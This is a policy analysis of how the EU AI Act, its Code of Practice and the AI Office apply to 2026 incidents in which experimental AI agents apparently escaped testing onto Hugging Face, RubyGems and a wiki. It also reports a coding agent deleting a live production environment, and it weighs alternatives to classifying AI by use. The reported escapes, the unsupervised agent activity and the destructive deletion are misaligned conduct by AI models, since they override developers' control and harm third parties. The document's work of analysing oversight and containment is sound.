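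Another approach is to rely on internal use. The Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model internally, including in the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This reading is persuasive when a company uses an unreleased model to write code for its products, because that work is arguably essential to a service for others. It is much less persuasive when the company only tests the model, because Recital 97 treats research before release separately, and counting tests as internal use would make nearly every test a form of commercial supply.

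The last is to apply the Act from the moment of escape. A Commission official told Euronews in October that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Scannell considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that somebody has put an escaped agent into service.

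On the wording alone, Scannell's argument is stronger. Supplying a product is an act by a company, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an escape, so this limit on the exemption helps the Commission less than it first seems to. The comparison with a virus has a similar weakness. A laboratory has to contain a virus because biosafety rules apply to laboratories, whether or not anyone sells the virus.

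The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose. If unreleased models were exempt, a company could keep its most dangerous model for itself and have no duty under the Act to contain it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left its controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, argues that the risk arises once the technology exists, even if the public cannot use it. He wants the Commission to clarify its reading of the exemption and says lawmakers need to update the Act if the exemption is as broad as critics think.

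The Act therefore probably covers the development of models that companies later sell, and may cover unreleased models that they use to run their business. The case that it covers purely experimental models is weak, and a court could well reject the argument that a model's escape places it on the market. This limit is awkward because the Act names loss of control as a danger, and developers often discover that danger in tests.

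### Which incidents must a provider report?

Article 55 requires reports on "serious incidents". The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

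The definition refers to harm that has already happened, so it does not clearly cover near misses. If an agent escaped and then stopped without causing harm, the developer might not have to report it, even though the escape would be important evidence that the developer could not contain the agent.

The Code adds reporting deadlines, which run from when a provider learns that its model was involved in an incident. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the report must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm, the root cause and any corrective action. The provider then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident,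 and a final report within 60 days after that. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The three OpenAI incidents fit these categories to very different degrees.

| Incident | Likely category under the Code | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Cybersecurity breach, five days | Yes |
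| RubyGems | Cybersecurity breach, if the agents attacked the site; otherwise unclear | Not by mid-September 2026 |
| German wiki | None that clearly fits | Press accounts conflict |

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Soares says the Act required one. Euractiv is more cautious, because the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, and it infers that OpenAI may read the duty narrowly. OpenAI's description of the tasks as harmless would support a narrow reading, but a four-day freeze on new accounts is hard to dismiss as no harm.

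Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a report but would not disclose when it arrived. OpenAI had at least an argument for not reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that a model can act against its developer's intentions without causing a security breach or measurable harm, and that the Code has no clear category for such cases.

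*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be reportable. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office. The argument seems right, and the incidents that escape reporting could include some of the most useful warnings. A regulator interested in loss of control would want to know about thousands of messages between unsupervised agents, even if the site they used was worthless.

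Deadlines also don't help when the provider fails to notice an incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. The AI Office now has a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool, which may help when a company's staff or customers notice an incident first.

The EU's reporting duty is still stronger than what applied in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though EU law might. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. However, reports under the Code go to authorities, not the public, so people outside the Commission may still learn of an incident only from the company or the press.

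### What the AI Office has done since August

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate a model, require safeguards and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says an evaluation can include access to source code. The Office can also fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers.

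The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies received requests. According to Nemko Digital, more than 30 companies received requests about copyright, and selected developers received a separate set about safety.

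By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

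The Commission also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, model monitoring and AI that improves itself. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts warned that leading developers were investing in more powerful models despite inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. Besides advising, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Such an alert can lead to an evaluation.

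As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a finding or a fine against either company. Four months is not long for a first investigation, especially when the company can dispute whether the law applies. But requests for information do not make a model safer. Uuk wrote in his newsletter in October that the Commission was being criticized for the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

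Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson mentioning this power on 11 September. Scannell, however, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest sanction. Scannell is right in practice, because the penalty for ignoring a request under Article 93 is a fine. A recall would also achieve little once people have downloaded a model's weights.

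A recall would be no use against an experimental model that was never on the market. A better measure against accidents like the one at Hugging Face would be to keep models under test off the internet until their developer can contain them. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab told Soares that regulators should clarify whether they could require such restrictions. Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards, but only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. That procedure suits a model that will be on sale for years, but it is slow for an agent in a test that may be over in a weekend. The developer can also reply that it has since shut that model down and moved on to another.

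## What could replace or repair classification by use?

A teacher pastes thirty essays into a general chatbot and asks for marks that will count towards her pupils' final grades. An online shop gives a coding agent access to its software, and the agent writes code, tests it and puts it on the live website without asking anyone.

Annex III covers grading. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot that a school uses for grading is high-risk unless its provider has consistently excluded such uses. If the provider has excluded them, the school may take over the provider's duties. Annex III does not cover coding, so a provider that sells its agent only for programming has no high-risk duties, even though such an agent can do a lot of damage. Amazon's Kiro, for example, deleted a live production environment. Few of the proposals for changing the Act would deal well with both cases.

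### Adding uses to Annex III

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by delegated act, a secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Article 7, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, sets two conditions. The systems must be intended for one of the eight existing areas, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that posed by systems already on the list. The Commission has to consider eleven factors, including how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, how easily its results can be reversed and whether it has caused harm. The Act therefore already treats autonomy as a reason for stricter rules, but only when the Commission updates the list, not when a provider classifies its own product.

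A new entry would not help the school, because grading is already on the list and the dispute is over what the chatbot's provider intends. For coding agents, the Commission could add the use of AI to change the software that runs power grids or waterworks, because critical infrastructure is an existing area. That would cover an agent at a power company but not the one at the online shop. If the shop's agent deletes the customer database, the shop loses money, but the risk condition covers only harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

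Comparing risks is also difficult. Gasiola and colleagues point out that neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines contains a specific method for calculating risk. Without an agreed scale, the Commission would have to show that an agent that might shut down a pumping station is at least as risky as, for example, a program that marks exams. It may also have to wait until 2 December 2027, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives for when the article starts to apply to Annex III.

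Adding a whole new area, such as software development, would take a new law. Article 112 sets the timetable for considering one.

| Deadline | What the Commission must review |
| --- | --- |
| Every year | The uses in Annex III and the list of bans |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether Annex III needs new or wider areas, and whether more systems need transparency duties |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
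| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it |

The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a new area proposed in August 2028 would become law around the end of 2031. Lawmakers can move faster. They added the ninth ban about six months after the Grok scandal, and the amending regulation's recitals link that ban to the duty to keep the list of bans under review. But lawmakers were able to attach the ban to the AI Omnibus, which they were already negotiating.

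The European Commission's draft guidelines present Articles 7 and 112 as the way to keep the list of high-risk uses "future-proof". As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a new high-risk use for agents or a further revision of the tiers. It is preparing guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the school's position without changing the law.

### Making general-purpose systems high-risk by default

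The draft guidelines already come close to treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, but a provider can avoid this by excluding high-risk uses in its materials. A stricter version would make every general-purpose system high-risk unless its provider had technically prevented the listed uses, much as the rejected Article Z would have.

The teacher's school would benefit because it would be only a deployer, and someone would have tested the chatbot for grading. The coding agent's provider would have to supply logs and a way to stop the agent if the agent could serve enough purposes to count as general-purpose. An agent that could only program might not qualify.

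A default rule would be expensive, because providers would have to prepare for uses that few of their customers want. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn of a similar problem with HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect access to jobs and services. An employer might have needed one just to advertise a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such paperwork leads senior managers to control how staff use AI, which discourages the experiments that reveal good uses for a new technology. The Texas bill would have burdened users more directly than a default rule for providers would, but providers would pass on some of their costs, and a small provider might stop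 selling in the EU.

Ferrario suggests a milder repair. He wants providers to state a system's purpose more precisely and to report qualities such as accuracy and robustness in a standard form that auditors can check. A school could then see whether a grading tool had become less accurate after an update. This would help buyers of specialised tools, but the provider of a general chatbot would still have to decide which of its thousands of uses to report on.

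### Four other bases for classification

Lawmakers could also classify AI by something other than its intended use. The table shows what four alternatives would mean for the two cases.

| Basis | Chatbot that grades pupils | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Strict rules if it is among the most capable systems, however well or badly it grades | Strict rules if it can, for example, find and exploit security flaws |
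| Autonomy and access to tools | Light rules, because it only suggests marks | Strict rules once it can change the live website |
| The company that develops it | Strict rules for a large developer, but none specific to grading | Strict rules for a large developer, none for a start-up |
| Concrete risk scenarios | Light rules for practice essays, strict rules for final grades | Light rules on a test copy of the website, stricter rules on the live one |

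**Capabilities.** The Act already classifies models by capability, with training compute as a stand-in. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that compute is attractive because it correlates strongly with capability within a given type of model, regulators can measure and verify it, and a high threshold spares small developers. Lawmakers could apply the same approach to whole systems, including agents.

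But training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could once roughly predict those abilities from the resources used in a model's initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved by learning to reason at length before it answered. The much smaller o1-mini could beat many leading models at maths and coding. A threshold for training compute also doesn't account for how many copies of a model work together. A coding agent could run a hundred copies of a small model and stay below the threshold, since copying a model requires no further training.

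Regulators could test for dangerous capabilities instead of classifying systems by use. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities, because finding one would bring new duties. Mandatory testing would reduce that problem, but someone would still have to decide which developers must test. Testing whether a chatbot can help with a cyberattack also would not show whether it marks essays fairly.

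**Autonomy and access to tools.** Gardhouse and colleagues want the rules for agents to focus more on the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what agents do. They don't propose new tiers, but a system based on their argument might distinguish three kinds of agent: those that only read data, those whose actions people can undo, and those that can take irreversible actions affecting others. The shop's agent would move up a tier when it got access to the live website. New permissions would then bring new duties, which they usually don't now. A lighter option would be a public register of agents, so that authorities could trace a misbehaving agent to a company.

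But the shop grants the permission, not the provider, so either a shop with five employees takes on duties it can hardly fulfil, or the provider must prepare every copy of its agent for the top tier. A sensible compromise would be for the provider to ship the agent with its most dangerous permissions locked and let customers unlock them only if they also turn on logs and approval steps. Autonomy would still be a poor replacement for Annex III, because the grading chatbot has very little of it, yet it may in effect decide all thirty marks if a tired teacher copies them without reading the essays.

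**The company.** Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the duties depend on who develops the most advanced AI. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on developing it in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Ball's earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that the company will remain a useful concept for regulators for longer than the model will.

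This approach would cover dangers that have little to do with any one model or use, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. If the EU adopted it without the Act's exemption for research and testing, it would also cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI would have duties because of what it spends, whether or not it had placed its research model on the market. Developers could also report regularly on the dangerous capabilities they had found, which would make it less important to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

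A developer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Five subsidiaries that spend $300 million each would all be below it, although the group spends $1.5 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to look through such arrangements, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller companies, and concede that they have no very good solution for risky systems behind the frontier. Recent laws in California and New York also base duties on the developer's characteristics, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that these laws may miss highly capable agents from small companies. A start-up that built the shop's coding agent on a downloaded model would probably escape such duties. The duties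 would also do little for the pupils, since a large developer could have excellent security and still offer a chatbot that marks essays badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose their approach as the only way to regulate AI, and it would work better alongside Annex III than as a replacement for it.

**Concrete risk scenarios.** Claudio Novelli and co-authors proposed in 2024 that the Act's risk levels should apply to specific scenarios rather than broad fields of use. Their method, borrowed in part from climate risk research, considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how well people can respond. For the grading chatbot, an assessor would ask whether the marks count, whether a teacher checks them and whether pupils can appeal. Only this one of the four bases distinguishes a practice essay from a final exam, or a test website from a live one.

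Classifying systems by the probability and severity of harm requires a judgment about every scenario, and the result depends on how the assessor combines the two. Suppose one coding agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a €10 million outage, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing €10,000 of damage. Multiplying probability by damage gives €1,000 for both. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies putting severity first, which would place the first agent in a higher class. A wrong exam grade is harder to score, because there is no agreed monetary value for a pupil's right to fair treatment. Regulators would have to fix the method in advance to prevent the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues warn about, but the more detail they fixed, the more the scheme would resemble another list.

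### Rules that depend less on classification

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife. Regulators cannot write a detailed rule for every use or set a single performance standard for a tool with so many functions, and liability helps only after someone has suffered harm. Coglianese and Crum therefore favour management-based regulation, which requires companies to identify the risks of their own products, plan how to control them and keep checking whether the plan works.

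The Act already uses this approach for high-risk systems and for the most advanced models. Extending it to all general-purpose systems would require the chatbot's provider to consider that people might use it for grading, even if the terms forbade it, and the coding agent's provider to consider that the agent might delete databases. This would cost much less than a full conformity assessment for every use.

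Its weakness is that companies largely choose their own plans. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, finds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, three American states now have laws on developers' safety frameworks, but the group says no American law yet requires those frameworks to deal adequately with the risks. The AI Office can reject an inadequate plan from the developer of an advanced model, but it would need far more staff to check the plans behind every chatbot and agent.

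Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to monitor agents continuously after release, because much of the information authorities now receive describes an agent before anyone has used it. As a first step, they suggest that a single body, such as the AI Office, collect the information companies already report under the Act. If a coding agent deleted a customer's data, the Office could check similar agents for the same fault before it caused an outage elsewhere. Monitoring could also show how often teachers use chatbots for grading, though those findings would not change a chatbot's classification under the draft guidelines.

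They accept that better drafting alone will not achieve this. The AI Office needs computing power as well as experts, but the Act gives no clear guidance on where to get it. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has priority access to national supercomputers. Continuous monitoring could also expose private conversations and business secrets, so regulators would do better to collect incident reports and aggregate figures than complete logs.

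Another option is to extend the test from the ban on intimate images to high-risk uses. A provider would have high-risk duties if a listed use of its system was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards against that use. The provider of the grading chatbot could no longer rely on its terms of service to avoid these duties if the chatbot still marked exams on request.

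The test works for intimate images because a provider can usually recognise the forbidden output. Grading has the same problem as the filters under Article Z, because a pupil who wants to improve her essay may get almost the same answer as a teacher who wants a mark. The coding agent is easier, since deleting a live database is clearly harmful and the agent's provider can require approval or an automatic backup first. But the word "reproducible" would need to change. An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks does not do so reproducibly, yet it would delete about a hundred across a million tasks. For agents, the test could be whether a harmful outcome is foreseeable at the scale at which customers use the product.

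### The case for leaving the tiers alone

The high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone, so nobody knows how well they work. By August 2028, when the Commission must report on whether Annex III needs new areas, the duties for Annex III uses will have applied for only eight months. If lawmakers changed the basis of classification before then, they would be relying on predictions about the current rules' effects, and some of those predictions depend on guidelines the Commission has not finished.

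Companies have also spent money preparing for the present rules. A firm with ten employees that makes a grading tool knows the tool is high-risk and can plan for December 2027. If lawmakers switched to classifying by scenario or level of autonomy, the firm would have to start again, probably without technical standards. The new system would need new standards from the same bodies, and the European Union's amending regulation acknowledges that late standards and late preparations by national authorities have already made compliance more burdensome than expected.

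Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, offers another reason to keep rules about uses. He considers it broadly feasible for a country to regulate how people use AI within its borders, but much harder to regulate the development of the most advanced systems, partly because governments cannot easily verify what developers are doing. For example, an inspector can visit a school and ask how it marks exams, but would find it harder to discover what a company on another continent is training.

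These are good reasons not to replace Annex III now, but weaker reasons to leave the rest of the Act unchanged. Guidelines on Article 25 would increase legal certainty for the school, and a duty to contain unreleased models would not affect the firm with the grading tool. The incidents of 2026 have already provided evidence about advanced agents, and lawmakers can act on it before the high-risk rules start.
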